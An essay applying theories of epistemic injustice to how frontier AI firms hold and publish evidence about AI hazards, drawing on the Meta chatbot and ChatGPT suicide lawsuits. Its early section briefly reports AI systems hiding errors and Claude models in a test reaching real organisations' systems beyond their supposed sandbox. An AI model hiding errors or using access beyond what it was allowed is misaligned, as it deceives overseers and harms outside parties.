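# Epistemic injustice in corporate control of knowledge about AI risk

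## The firms, what they know, and three ways of being wronged as a knower

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, a person who holds knowledge, passes it on and uses it to make sense of her own life. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the idea its standard form in a 2007 book, and other philosophers have since applied it to illness, disability, asylum and other subjects. It may also apply to frontier AI firms, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among them). These firms test their own models, keep the results and decide what to publish, and they have a large say in the terms everyone else uses to discuss it. People disagree about whether this control wrongs others as knowers, wrongs them in some more ordinary way, or does not wrong them.

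In Meta's own tests, its AI chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The notice is about Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who cited the tests as an expert witness in the state of New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. While the result stayed inside Meta, neither McCoy nor the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had it, and neither did any family whose child had come to harm in a conversation with a chatbot. Torrez and McCoy got the result through litigation, which few families could afford alone. In Meta's favour, the product was unreleased, according to the headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), and firms run tests to catch such failures before launch. But the result still bore on how well Meta can protect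 children from its chatbots, and until the litigation only Meta had figures on that question.

### What a firm holds and what it publishes

Hazard evidence is any information relevant to the harm an AI system may do. Firms hold it in four main forms: results of pre-release tests, records of incidents, data on how people use the product, and warnings from their own staff.

Testing a model usually means giving it prompts and grading its answers, so the results depend heavily on which prompts are used. This is one of the issues in the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's summary of his parents' complaint, OpenAI's model GPT-4o recognised self-harm content in 100% of tests that used a single prompt, but in only 73.5% of tests that used longer dialogues. Raine's conversations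 were long. OpenAI published the lower figure in August 2025, about four months after he died, and his parents argue, in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, that the defect only became apparent then. The date when OpenAI first ran the longer tests matters a lot, because it determines whether the firm withheld the result before Raine's death or had failed to run the tests by then.

Incident records cover what models have done wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. Some of the systems hid errors, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). OpenAI also said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI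 reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

A firm can hold evidence without knowing what is in it. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic, though it is a consultant's commentary and so a weaker source than a firm's own account. In a set of tests, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were inside a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online, and three models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic did not discover the intrusions until late July, when a rival firm's disclosure prompted it to reread its old test records. It managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

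Usage data records real conversations. Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, Fortune (2025) reported. Yet OpenAI's moderation tool scored the last image he uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk, according to Tech Policy Press's account of the complaint. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that a full reading of the chats shows it did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Nobody outside the case can settle this dispute from excerpts, and the flags and risk scores come from OpenAI's own systems.

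Staff warnings reach outsiders mostly through courts and resignations. Internal documents in the New Mexico case indicated that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved letting minors use its AI companions, and that safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, according to the news report *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (LexisNexis). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the jury also heard from whistleblowers who had left the company. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing on GPT-4o into one week. These are one side's allegations, but Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, did say publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and according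 to the same complaint Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

Outsiders usually get a system card, the document that a firm publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. Some firms also publish risk reports, in which they argue for their own estimates of how dangerous their models are. A fairly typical system card addendum is the one for GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, in which OpenAI compared the August and October 2025 versions on a scale where higher is better. Scores rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on conversations about mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance.

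OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the 0.273 score. It cautioned, reasonably, that the evaluations were new and that the error rates did not represent average traffic. Readers therefore cannot work out how many people got a bad answer in August without knowing how often such conversations come up, and the firm keeps that usage data. Because the evaluation was new, people who used the August version could not have checked its score at the time, and perhaps OpenAI had not seen it by then either.

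### Fricker's two kinds of injustice, and a later addition

A firm that keeps such evidence to itself may be negligent or deceptive, or may break consumer law. Epistemic injustice is a narrower wrong. Fricker (2007, ch. 1) applies the term to wrongs that a person suffers "specifically in her capacity as a knower", and distinguishes two forms.

Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Fricker's main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson, a young black man in Alabama in 1935, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a boyhood accident. Robinson testifies truthfully that he used to help Ewell with her chores because he felt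 sorry for her. The white jurors take a black man's pity for a white girl as an affront, lose what trust they had in him, and convict. Fricker insists that they sincerely believe he is guilty, because prejudice has distorted their judgement of him as a speaker.

Low credibility amounts to testimonial injustice only when prejudice causes it. Fricker imagines an ethicist who finds a man listed under medical sciences on the web and takes him for a medic, when in fact he works on medical ethics. She therefore discounts his view on a question in moral philosophy. This innocent mistake does him no testimonial injustice, and Fricker thinks the same even if the web search was hopelessly careless. The central case involves identity prejudice, which is directed at people because of their social group and affects them across different parts of life, such as court, work and school. Fricker calls injustice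 of that sort systematic.

Fricker also recognizes smaller cases, which she calls incidental. If the referees of a science journal have a dogmatic prejudice against a research method, they do a testimonial injustice to the authors who use it. So a researcher outside the AI firms could have a complaint of this kind without belonging to an oppressed group, although it would be more local than Robinson's.

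Credibility excess, which is more credibility than the evidence about a speaker warrants, is harder to classify as an injustice. Patients who overrate their family doctor's expertise may burden him, but they do not insult him as a knower, and Fricker concludes that a single instance of excess is not a testimonial injustice. A lifetime of it might be, if it leaves someone arrogant and closed to criticism. She also doubts that people compete for credibility, since a hearer can match her trust in each speaker to the evidence. That view is difficult to apply to a committee with room for six witnesses, where inviting one person can mean excluding another.

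Hermeneutical injustice can begin before a person speaks. She cannot understand an important experience, or cannot communicate it, because her group has had less than a fair part in shaping shared concepts. Fricker's standard example is Carmita Wood, whose case *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) describes in detail. Wood, a Black single mother of two, took a job in a physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. A promotion five years later brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor who repeatedly touched her against her will. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic pain in one arm. She applied for a transfer, did not get it, and quit.

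When Wood claimed unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left, and she could say only that her reasons were personal. The New York Department of Labor rejected her claim, then rejected her appeal. In 1975 she asked for help from Lin Farley, a former colleague, and Farley's feminist consciousness-raising group, where every member had been through something similar. The women decided to hold a public meeting, needed a name for its subject, and chose "sexual harassment".

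The professor had already wronged Wood, and the lack of a concept wronged her again. This second wrong may have had no culprit, since the official could have listened in good faith. *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (Fricker 2016) treats hermeneutical injustice as purely structural, meaning that individuals can collude in it but no one perpetrates it. The professor also lacked the concept, but he benefited from its absence.

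Fricker thought that Wood could not make proper sense of her treatment even to herself. Clanchy and several earlier critics find this hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek out a feminist group. It is much less controversial that Wood could not make the official understand. That is enough for Fricker's account, because it also covers Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, who fully understands that a religious fanatic is stalking him. He could explain this to almost anyone except the police, whose form has no box for it.

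Many groups have their own interpretive tools. Goetze (2018) calls this hermeneutical dissent in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*. The philosopher Kristie Dotson's term "contributory injustice" refers to the refusal to use concepts that a marginalised group has already developed, which prevents its members from adding to shared knowledge.

### The wrong and its consequences

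Fricker calls the injustice itself the primary harm and the damage that follows it secondary harm, terms that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* also uses. The primary harm to Robinson is that the jury degrades him as someone who can give knowledge to others, an ability that Fricker ties closely to being a reasoning person at all. The primary harm to Wood is the unequal footing on which she had to make herself understood. Robinson's conviction and Wood's lost benefit are secondary harms. Some secondary harms are epistemic, because people who are repeatedly disbelieved may lose confidence in their own minds and give up true beliefs too easily.

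This matters for AI because the secondary harms are much easier to see. Suppose a firm hides a bad test result and its product then injures someone. Even if the injury is terrible and the firm is liable, nobody has suffered an epistemic injustice unless the firm or somebody else has also wronged a person as a knower. Conversely, if a firm's engineers dismiss a researcher's correct warning out of prejudice, they wrong her as a knower even if they happen to fix the fault the next week and nobody gets hurt.

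### Information, concepts and credibility

A person may be held back as a knower because she lacks information, because she lacks concepts, or because people do not believe her. Fricker illustrates the difference between the first two with an example from British cinema. Films made after the Second World War left out the black Caribbean and African soldiers who had fought in it. White Britons who forgot about those soldiers had the concepts they needed but lacked the facts. Fricker treats this as a failure of belief and evidence, whereas hermeneutical injustice is a failure of intelligibility. The two can overlap where a dominant group suppresses concepts along with facts.

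Before his lawsuit, Torrez was in the same position as the cinema audience, because he would have understood the 67% figure at once if someone had given it to him. A person who has come to depend on a chatbot may be in a different position. OpenAI now grades its models on "emotional reliance", but a user who experienced something like that before the phrase was current might have been as unable to describe it to an official as Wood was. Vocabulary lags behind every new technology for a while, so this would be a hermeneutical injustice only if some group had less than a fair part in making the words.

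An academic whose published findings are dismissed by a firm has both information and concepts, but the firm does not treat him as credible. A credibility problem can also arise before anyone speaks. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, takes up an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in which a court keeps using an old list of expert witnesses, all white men, because no official has updated it. Other experts are left out because nobody asks them, not because anyone disbelieves them.

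A lack of evidence can easily be mistaken for prejudice against the person giving an account. A mother might say that a chatbot deepened her son's despair, while the company denies it and keeps the logs and test results to itself. A regulator who finds her account unproven may be giving her as much credibility as the available evidence supports. If so, he is not prejudiced, and on Fricker's definition he does her no testimonial injustice. She is still badly off because the logs are missing, and releasing them would fix that. Releasing them would help her much less if the regulator doubts mothers, poor people, or anyone who gets upset in his office.

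There are four views of the firms' control. The first is that corporate secrecy is a wrong but not an epistemic injustice, partly because Fricker later reserved her two categories for wrongs that are not simply deliberate. The second is that firms reject concepts that outsiders have already developed. The third treats information about danger as a good and holds that the public gets less than its fair share of it. The fourth, more sympathetic to the firms, is that their control is largely justified. Which view is right depends on five disputed questions: whether firms hold evidence about hazards that the public lacks, whether outside researchers get less credibility than they deserve, whether industry insiders get too much credibility in policy, whether critics who focus on present harms go unheard, and whether firms and officials dismiss reports from users and affected communities as anecdotes.

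## The view that corporate secrecy is a wrong but not epistemic injustice

A firm that hides a bad test result may deceive its customers and endanger them. On a strict reading of Fricker, it still does them neither testimonial nor hermeneutical injustice. Much of the support for this reading comes from Fricker herself. In her 2017 chapter, Fricker groups the two under the label "discriminatory epistemic injustice" and asks that the category stay narrow. (She leaves room beside it for a distributive kind, in which people get less than their fair share of a good such as information, so the strict view is really a claim about the discriminatory kind.)

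Fricker's reason concerns intention. Someone who commits a testimonial injustice misjudges a speaker in good faith, as Tom Robinson's jurors did. Someone who sets out to make a truthful person look unreliable may know that the person is right, and may be doing it for that reason. Fricker wants separate names for such manipulation and for what she calls "systemic riggings of the epistemic economy". She does not think manipulation is the lesser wrong, and she notes that attacks on an opponent's credibility are routine in political campaigns. But she developed the concept partly to describe how even conscientious, well-meaning people fail to take in what others tell them, and applying it to liars as well would make that failure harder to see.

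Concealment resembles testimonial injustice even less than a smear does. While Meta kept its 67% failure rate internal, most of the families who might have wanted the figure had not told Meta anything, so Meta had no testimony of theirs to disbelieve. The older concepts of deception and negligence fit better. A firm deceives people if it leads them to believe what it knows to be false, and it is negligent if it fails to look for a danger it ought to have looked for. In the Raine case, the choice between the two depends on when OpenAI first ran its longer self-harm tests, not on what its staff thought of Adam Raine as a speaker.

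A company's silence about AI risk may not be a wrong. After its assistant Bing Chat misbehaved in 2023, Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on them. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a report would have helped researchers but was not in the company's public relations interests. This is a reason to think less of Microsoft, but it does not establish that Microsoft owed anyone a report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in their filings. It cautions that a risk's absence from a filing does not show that the company breached a duty, because materiality (roughly, whether a fact matters enough to investors) depends on the company as a whole. Anyone who alleges deception or negligence has to address questions like these. People who allege epistemic injustice can seem to skip them, which is one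 reason to be wary of that allegation here.

### Ripley and Greenleaf

Fricker explains the role of intention with an example from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. When Dickie Greenleaf disappears, his lover, Marge Sherwood, rightly suspects that Ripley has killed him. Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, is desperate to find out what happened, but he dismisses her suspicion by saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Ripley has used dismissive or falsely sympathetic remarks to exploit the sexism of the day, so that Greenleaf sees Marge only as a hysterical, lovelorn woman. Maitra (2010) points out in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that Marge begins to fit this description under the repeated put-downs.

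Greenleaf does Marge a testimonial injustice, but Ripley does not, because he has no doubts about her. Fricker tentatively calls what he does "third-personal intentional gaslighting". Gaslighting usually means manipulating someone into distrusting her own mind, whereas Ripley manipulates a third person into distrusting Marge's.

A firm could be in Ripley's position. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the firm's own tests confirm this, but its lobbyists tell officials that she is an alarmist who does not understand the technology, and the officials ignore her. The parallel holds if the lobbyists know she is right and exploit a prejudice the officials already have, perhaps against women in engineering or against academics who have never built a product. In that case, the firm causes the officials to commit testimonial injustice.

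The parallel no longer holds if the example changes slightly. If the firm shows the officials doctored figures, the officials distrust the researcher because the evidence they have seen contradicts her. Fricker would call this an innocent error, so nobody commits a testimonial injustice, although the firm has behaved at least as badly as before. Or the lobbyists may believe what they are saying. A company's communications staff may have picked up a low opinion of outside critics without ever seeing the test results, which would make them much more like Greenleaf than Ripley. An outsider with only the firm's public statement cannot tell these cases apart, though internal messages might show which one occurred.

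Maitra challenges Fricker's treatment of innocent error. Fricker's 2007 book describes a hearer who distrusts a shy man because he avoids her eyes and pauses as if to work out his story. Such behaviour is a fairly reliable sign of lying, so Fricker concludes that the hearer has done nothing wrong and the speaker suffers no testimonial injustice. In Maitra's version, the speaker is a rape victim and the hearer is a police officer who dismisses her on the same sign without checking further. He seems to wrong her, given his job and how much she has at stake. A regulator who handles complaints about chatbots is in a similar position. "The company knows its own product best" may be a sound rule of thumb, but an official who relies on it and looks no further may still wrong the person complaining. Maitra claims only that these cases are messier than Fricker's argument suggests, not that every such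 mistake is an injustice.

Maitra also notes that, on Fricker's reading, Greenleaf is not epistemically culpable for disbelieving Marge. So officials who fall for a smear might commit a testimonial injustice but deserve little blame, while the firm commits a different wrong and deserves most of the blame. This is not odd, because Fricker does not use "testimonial injustice" to measure guilt.

### Five conditions, and three people they might fit

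Prejudice is not the only thing that could make it unjust to disregard someone as a knower. Byskov (2020), in *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an “Injustice”?*, takes two conditions from Fricker's book and adds three of his own:

- **Disadvantage:** the exclusion leaves the person worse off, in knowledge or in material terms.
- **Prejudice:** the exclusion involves unfair sentiments about her.
- **Stakeholder:** the decision affects her. Byskov would do his neighbour no injustice by ignoring his advice on a tax return, unless he owed the neighbour money and a botched return would stop him repaying it.
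- **Epistemic:** she knows something relevant. Airline passengers care a great deal about how the pilot flies, but most of them have nothing useful to tell him.
- **Social justice:** she already suffers other injustices. An Ivy League graduate whom people nearly always believe does not meet this condition when somebody, for once, doubts him.

Byskov writes that each condition "must" hold, which suggests that a case has to meet all five. But when he explains how to apply them, he says that no condition is enough alone, that a case that meets more of them is a greater injustice, and that some weigh more than others (social justice more than epistemic, for example). In his conclusion, he requires at least two. Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Epistemic injustice in Climate Adaptation*, apply the conditions to the exclusion of Indigenous peoples from climate planning. They find that this case meets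 all five, but say that other cases need not and that each case should be judged separately.

The table applies the conditions to one regulator's decision about whether a chatbot that did badly in its maker's unpublished tests should stay on the market. The regulator has disregarded the researcher, a salaried professor who found the fault independently. The injured user, who is poor and belongs to an ethnic minority, has told the regulator what happened to her, without effect.

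| Condition | General public | Outside researcher | Injured user from a disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage | Yes: people run a risk they cannot weigh | Probably: her standing and work suffer | Yes: she has an injury and no remedy |
| Prejudice | No, if the firm hides the tests from everyone | Depends on why the regulator disregarded her | Depends on why the regulator disregarded her |
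| Stakeholder | Yes, for users and their families | No more than anyone else | Yes |
| Epistemic | Mostly no | Yes: she found the fault | Yes: she knows what the chatbot did to her |
| Social justice | Not as a whole | Usually no | Yes |

The public meets Byskov's minimum of two conditions, disadvantage and stakeholder. But he is unlikely to accept that this makes the secrecy an epistemic injustice, because passengers on a badly flown plane meet the same two conditions and he denies that ignoring them wrongs them as knowers. Which conditions a case meets therefore matters more than how many. The public does not meet the two closest to the idea of wronging a knower, since most people know nothing about the chatbot's faults that the regulator needs to hear, and a firm that hides its results from everyone is not acting on prejudice.

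The professor's case depends on prejudice. Byskov and Hyams mention an expert witness whose testimony a court discounts because of her skin colour or tone of voice. Even though she has no stake in the trial, the prejudice and the damage to her standing can amount to an injustice. The professor could claim a similar injustice if the regulator ignored her because she is a woman, but not if he ignored her because her sample was tiny. A procedure can also be prejudiced, as in Anderson's example of the outdated list of expert witnesses.

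The injured user meets the four of Byskov's five conditions that don't concern prejudice. If the regulator doubts her because she is poor, she meets the fifth as well, and Fricker would also recognise the injustice. If he doubts her only because the firm has withheld the logs, Fricker would find no testimonial injustice, but on Byskov's sliding scale it looks like quite a serious injustice. Byskov's conditions therefore support the strict view when applied to the general public, but count against it when applied to people like her.

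Whether corporate secrecy counts as epistemic injustice also depends on how broadly one reads the prejudice condition. Byskov and Hyams widen it to cover exclusion for any unjustified reason, including political reasons, because such reasons are unrelated to what people know. Commercial reasons would presumably qualify as well. A firm that ignored the professor because her finding would delay a launch would then meet the condition even if it did not have a low opinion of her. A defender of the strict view would say that Fricker warned against this kind of stretching.

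Perrine, in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, goes further and drops the requirement of prejudice. A company that releases chemicals at the federally required level can make people nearby infertile without thinking badly of them, and Perrine sees no reason why harming knowers should require prejudice either. He proposes that people suffer testimonial injustice when something interferes in an important way with their capacity to give knowledge. This covers censorship, rules that stop people testifying, and obstacles to learning, so a firm that kept researchers away from its data might well commit testimonial injustice.

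This solution has serious problems. Perrine admits that he has no criterion for which interferences are important. He also does not count a hearer's disbelief as an interference, so the jury's refusal to believe Tom Robinson would not in itself be a testimonial injustice. Because his definition can include unpublished test results but not this standard example, it probably describes something other than epistemic injustice.

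### A gap that nobody can yet fill

Hermeneutical injustice needs a separate test because it does not require a prejudiced hearer. *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* (Clanchy 2023) divides Fricker's account into four conditions. Three are familiar from Carmita Wood's case: a person has an interest in being understood, a gap in shared concepts frustrates that interest, and the gap exists because a group had an unfairly small part in making those concepts (its "hermeneutical marginalisation"). The fourth is that the person belongs to that group.

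Many AI hazards do not fit because they are not about the person. That a model might help someone build a weapon is a fact about the model, and nobody is struggling to convey an experience of it. A user's dependence on a chatbot is a better candidate, though at first the engineers may have had no better words for it than the users did. *Epistemic Disadvantage* (Goldstein 2022) quotes Fricker on a similar case from medicine, in which someone has a condition that affects her social behaviour at a time when doctors still misunderstand it and rarely diagnose it. She cannot explain herself and may suffer badly for it, but Fricker calls this "circumstantial epistemic bad luck" because nobody has kept her from helping to develop the concept she lacks.

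Clanchy would drop the condition that the victim belong to the marginalised group, so more of the public could count as victims. If teenagers had no part in choosing the terms in which firms and regulators discuss dependence on chatbots, a prosperous middle-aged user who could not make others understand his own dependence might also be a victim. But Clanchy still requires that some group's marginalisation cause the gap in understanding, so a hazard that nobody understands, including the people who built the system, does not qualify.

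Goldstein uses the term "epistemic disadvantage" for unintended harms to people who lack the concepts to explain themselves and who are left out of a specialist discussion for good reason. Her main example should worry any firm that hopes to plead ignorance. In the 1940s, some doctors mistook curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles, for an anaesthetic, and operated on patients, many of them infants and small children, who could feel everything but could not move. Some patients complained of pain, but doctors did not take them seriously until 1947, when Smith and colleagues described what a trained observer had felt under the drug.

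Goldstein attributes the mistake about curare partly to bad luck. Other doctors had published enthusiastic reports, and staff checked blood pressure and heart rate, which rise with pain, only every 20 to 30 minutes. But she agrees that the patients suffered testimonial injustice. Everyone had the concept of pain, and the doctors discounted the patients' reports because of who made them. So an honest gap in knowledge can last longer than it should because experts do not believe the people who could close it. If users were already telling a firm that its chatbot got worse in long conversations, the firm could no longer say that nobody knew.

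Unlike Fricker, Goldstein would reserve "epistemic injustice" for cases with "a kind of deliberateness", although she accepts that implicit bias can produce testimonial injustice. She also considers it unjust for a dominant group to keep information from others to maintain its power. Deliberate corporate secrecy might therefore be a fairly central case of epistemic injustice as she uses the term. Fricker's usage seems more helpful, because English already had plenty of words for hiding things but none for what Greenleaf does to Marge.

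### Blame without intention

The strict view works best when firms either lie or make honest mistakes, but much of what goes wrong inside a company is probably neither. Fricker insists that an unintended wrong can still be blameworthy, and she assumes that prejudiced thinking almost always is, to some degree. She also describes hearers who are partly complicit in their own failure to understand. When a speaker's message threatens their status or comfort, they can easily slip into self-interested or lazy denial. This differs from understanding perfectly and pretending not to, because such denial is, she writes, "not quite on purpose, or not in the normal conscious way".

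In a hypothetical case, a contractor warns a product manager a week before a launch that the chatbot encourages users who talk about suicide. She remembers that he is not an engineer, that he has complained before and that his English is poor, and she sincerely concludes that he is unreliable. Unlike Ripley, she has misjudged the speaker rather than buried a warning she believed. Prejudice contributed to her misjudgment, and the launch gave her a reason not to resist it. This is a testimonial injustice even on Fricker's strict definition, and the manager is to blame for it.

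In *Knowing Better*, Freedman defines motivated ignorance as an incentivised absence of knowledge that spares members of a dominant social group from reflecting on their privileges. She distinguishes it from wilful ignorance, though other philosophers use the terms interchangeably. A firm's staff may also have a reason not to know, although they are not a dominant social group in quite her sense.

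People can also avoid evidence before anyone presents it. Maitra imagines David, who thinks black people are lazy because of the few he sees in his apartment building. He would change his mind if he got to know other black neighbours, but he dislikes black people and keeps away from them. Fricker's official definition of prejudice requires resistance to counter-evidence, and David never encounters any. Maitra counts him as prejudiced anyway, since otherwise people could avoid counting as prejudiced by being careless about evidence. A firm that never interviews the users who complain, because its staff look down on them, is much like David.

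How much blame a hearer deserves depends on what she could have found out. Fricker writes in her 2016 paper, "If she could have known better, then she should have known better." This test is demanding for a firm, which has the logs, the test results and the staff to read them, but less so for an official who has only the firm's word. Fricker also imagines a small group manipulating what a society knows in a way that no individual could reasonably detect.

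None of this turns bare secrecy into testimonial or hermeneutical injustice. If nobody has told the firm anything and no concept is missing, a motive for looking away makes the firm more blameworthy but does not change the kind of wrong. The case is different when a motive affects which concepts people share. Fricker describes a dominant white community that keeps a black community's concepts out of general use because it has an interest in not understanding them. She accepts that this is a hermeneutical injustice to the black community, even though self-interest helped to produce it, because white hearers lack the concepts they would need.

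## The view that firms refuse concepts outsiders have already built

When a dominant group keeps a concept out of general use, Fricker still describes the result as a gap in shared resources. Kristie Dotson holds that if one group has built a concept and offered it to another, the second group's refusal needs explaining. Applied to AI, the view is that outsiders already have words for some of the harms AI products do, and that firms decline to use them. This complaint is separate from secrecy, since a firm could publish every test result and still refuse to use those words.

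### Dotson's argument

Dotson made her case in a 2012 article that treats Fricker's 2007 book as a warning of how hard it is to write about exclusion without excluding anyone. Her first complaint, which Goetze quotes, is that Fricker assumes "there is but one set of collective hermeneutical resources", meaning the words, concepts and shared understandings people use to interpret their lives. If everyone drew on a single set, a concept missing from it would be missing for everyone, much as Carmita Wood and the benefits official both lacked the concept of "sexual harassment".

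Marginalised groups often have concepts of their own. Goetze's example is Tyler Ford, an agender activist who has described strangers struggling to decide which sex Ford is. Ford and other agender people have a word for having no gender and understand one another, so when a stranger can't follow, it is the stranger who lacks the concept.

Dotson concludes that such cases are contributory injustices, and that the fault lies with hearers who could adopt the concept but keep using ones biased against the speaker's group. Catala (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?*, gives "heteronormativity" and "white supremacy" as examples of concepts that non-dominant groups have produced and dominant groups have refused to adopt. Wood's case was different because nobody had yet made the concept she needed.

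Fricker replies that she never assumed a single stock of meanings. Her "collective" resource includes only meanings that almost anyone can use and expect almost anyone else to understand, which leaves room for any number of local ones. Her example comes from Mike and Trevor Phillips, who grew up in post-war Britain as children of Caribbean immigrants. White Britons debated whether to accept or reject the newcomers, who already thought of themselves as British citizens and never believed Britain had that choice.

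Fricker and Dotson agree that local concepts exist, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about fault, since Fricker thinks no individual perpetrates a hermeneutical injustice. In *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011), Rebecca Mason distinguishes the hermeneutical injustice that marginalised people suffer from the blameworthy ignorance of dominant groups. Her distinction is useful because the two call for different remedies. A new word would have helped Wood in 1974, but it would not help Ford, because Ford already has one.

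### How powerful people avoid learning

*Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, a 2012 article by Gaile Pohlhaus, explains how such ignorance can last. Pohlhaus starts from two ways in which knowers are social. People's social position affects what they have reason to notice, and they depend on others for the tools of knowing, such as language, concepts, methods and standards of judgement.

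These two facts affect people with and without power differently. Those without it live in a world that others have arranged, so they have to learn the dominant concepts to keep a job or deal with an official. They also find out where those concepts fail. In a chapter of Kidd, Medina and Pohlhaus's *The Routledge Handbook of Epistemic Injustice* (2017), Kim Hall quotes Pohlhaus's remark that people in such positions are "well situated to know this". Powerful people meet fewer failures, since the common concepts developed around lives like theirs, and they can manage without learning anyone else's. When they meet a concept for something they have never had to notice, they may think it doesn't refer to anything.

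Pohlhaus calls the resulting refusal to learn "wilful hermeneutical ignorance". This is a condition of the hearer, and contributory injustice is the wrong the speaker suffers because of it. The ignorance may count as "wilful" if the hearer has the means to learn, has a reason not to, and suffers no consequences for remaining ignorant. He need not make a conscious decision.

She develops the idea from the trial of Tom Robinson, which she thinks Fricker's analysis doesn't fully explain. The jurors distrust Robinson, but they also cannot make sense of his pity for Mayella Ewell. Robinson's black neighbours would presumably have understood it. The jurors could have learned to understand it too, but only by giving up the belief that every white person in their town ranked above him.

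People can be wilfully ignorant of work they can easily read. In *Epistemic Injustice in White Academic Feminism*, Donnelly accuses white feminist academics of this in their treatment of work by women of colour. These academics read for a living and oppose oppression by conviction, so neither lack of access nor open hostility explains this very well. Dotson quotes the philosopher María Lugones, who describes white women ignoring or stereotyping women of colour while standing among them, and observes that the white women's world is complete without her.

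### Three orders of exclusion

Dotson (2018), in *Conceptualiser l’oppression épistémique*, the French version of an article from 2014, sorts exclusions by the smallest change people would have to make to end them. She takes the scheme from Jean Bartunek and Michael Moch, who studied how organisations change. They call the templates that give experience shape and meaning "schemata". An organisation can act more consistently on the schemata it has, replace one of them, or train its members to notice their schemata and alter them when necessary.

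Dotson illustrates the three orders with Plato's cave, where prisoners sit chained in a row and watch shadows on a wall. In her version, the prisoners in the middle and on the right hold an unfounded prejudice against those on the left and discount what they say. This is a first-order exclusion, of which testimonial injustice is the standard case. The prejudiced prisoners already value credibility but misjudge who has it, so they need only apply their own standard properly to correct the exclusion.

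Next she supposes that the prisoners on the left see some shadows that nobody else can. The common language has no names for these shadows because it developed to describe what the others see. This second-order exclusion corresponds to hermeneutical injustice, and ending it requires new concepts.

For the third order, Dotson adds unseen people who bring food, always starting from the right. Only the prisoner at the far left has never heard a voice to her left, and her different experience suggests to her that the cave is larger than it seems. She has all the words she needs to explain this clearly, but the others call her mad or dangerous, or they laugh.

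More information will not help her, because the prisoners interpret whatever she tells them using the concepts it calls into question. Better listening will not be enough either. Even if they decide that she is honest and intelligent, what she describes still sounds impossible to them, so they conclude that she is mistaken. If they then examine their own assumptions, they can only use those same assumptions to do it. Bailey (2014), in *The Unlevel Knowing Field*, writes that people's shared resources are "inadequate for understanding their inadequacy". The prisoners have to trust the speaker and accept new concepts, as in the first two orders, but they also have to recognise that their whole outlook is one among several.

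Dotson calls the obstacle "resilience", the amount of disturbance a system of knowledge can absorb before it has to reorganise. She does not regard it as simply a defect, because people whose outlook collapsed at every surprise could not learn anything, or even notice that something had changed.

The glossary entry *contributory injustice* quotes an everyday example from Pohlhaus. An employer who wants to be fair to workers who bear children might stretch the category of disability leave to cover maternity leave. He may have listened carefully and have all the facts, but Pohlhaus thinks he has misunderstood the problem, because he still pictures a worker as someone who doesn't give birth. She wants him to give up that idea and start again.

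The line between the second and third orders is not very sharp. Bailey gives "marital rape" as a second-order case, in which women lacked a public name for what happened to them. But she notes that the phrase is a contradiction to anyone who thinks marriage entitles a husband to sex. Such a person can learn the phrase and still have no use for it until he changes his mind about marriage, which looks more like a third-order change. Dotson avoids real cases because she aims to define epistemic oppression, not to show that it occurs, so her cave example doesn't show how common third-order exclusion is.

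Dotson considers the objection that all three orders come down to social and political power. She grants that someone with enormous power might be able to fight all of them. But she argues that the main difficulty in the first two orders is that people with an advantage don't want to give it up, while in the third it is that they struggle to see that anything is wrong. Bartunek and Moch compared third-order change to mystical experience and warned of the anger and loss that come with it. Bailey thinks Dotson relies too much on thinking, and would add poetry, song and prayer to the ways of bringing this change about. A company seems unlikely to put these into a procedure, but the warning about loss is practical, because people who have built careers on a set of measures will not enjoy learning what the measures miss.

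### What a charge has to show

Together, Dotson's and Pohlhaus's arguments imply five conditions for a charge of contributory injustice. The concept must exist, the hearer must have encountered it, he must be able to use it, his refusal to use it must serve his position, and the refusal must damage the speaker's ability to contribute.

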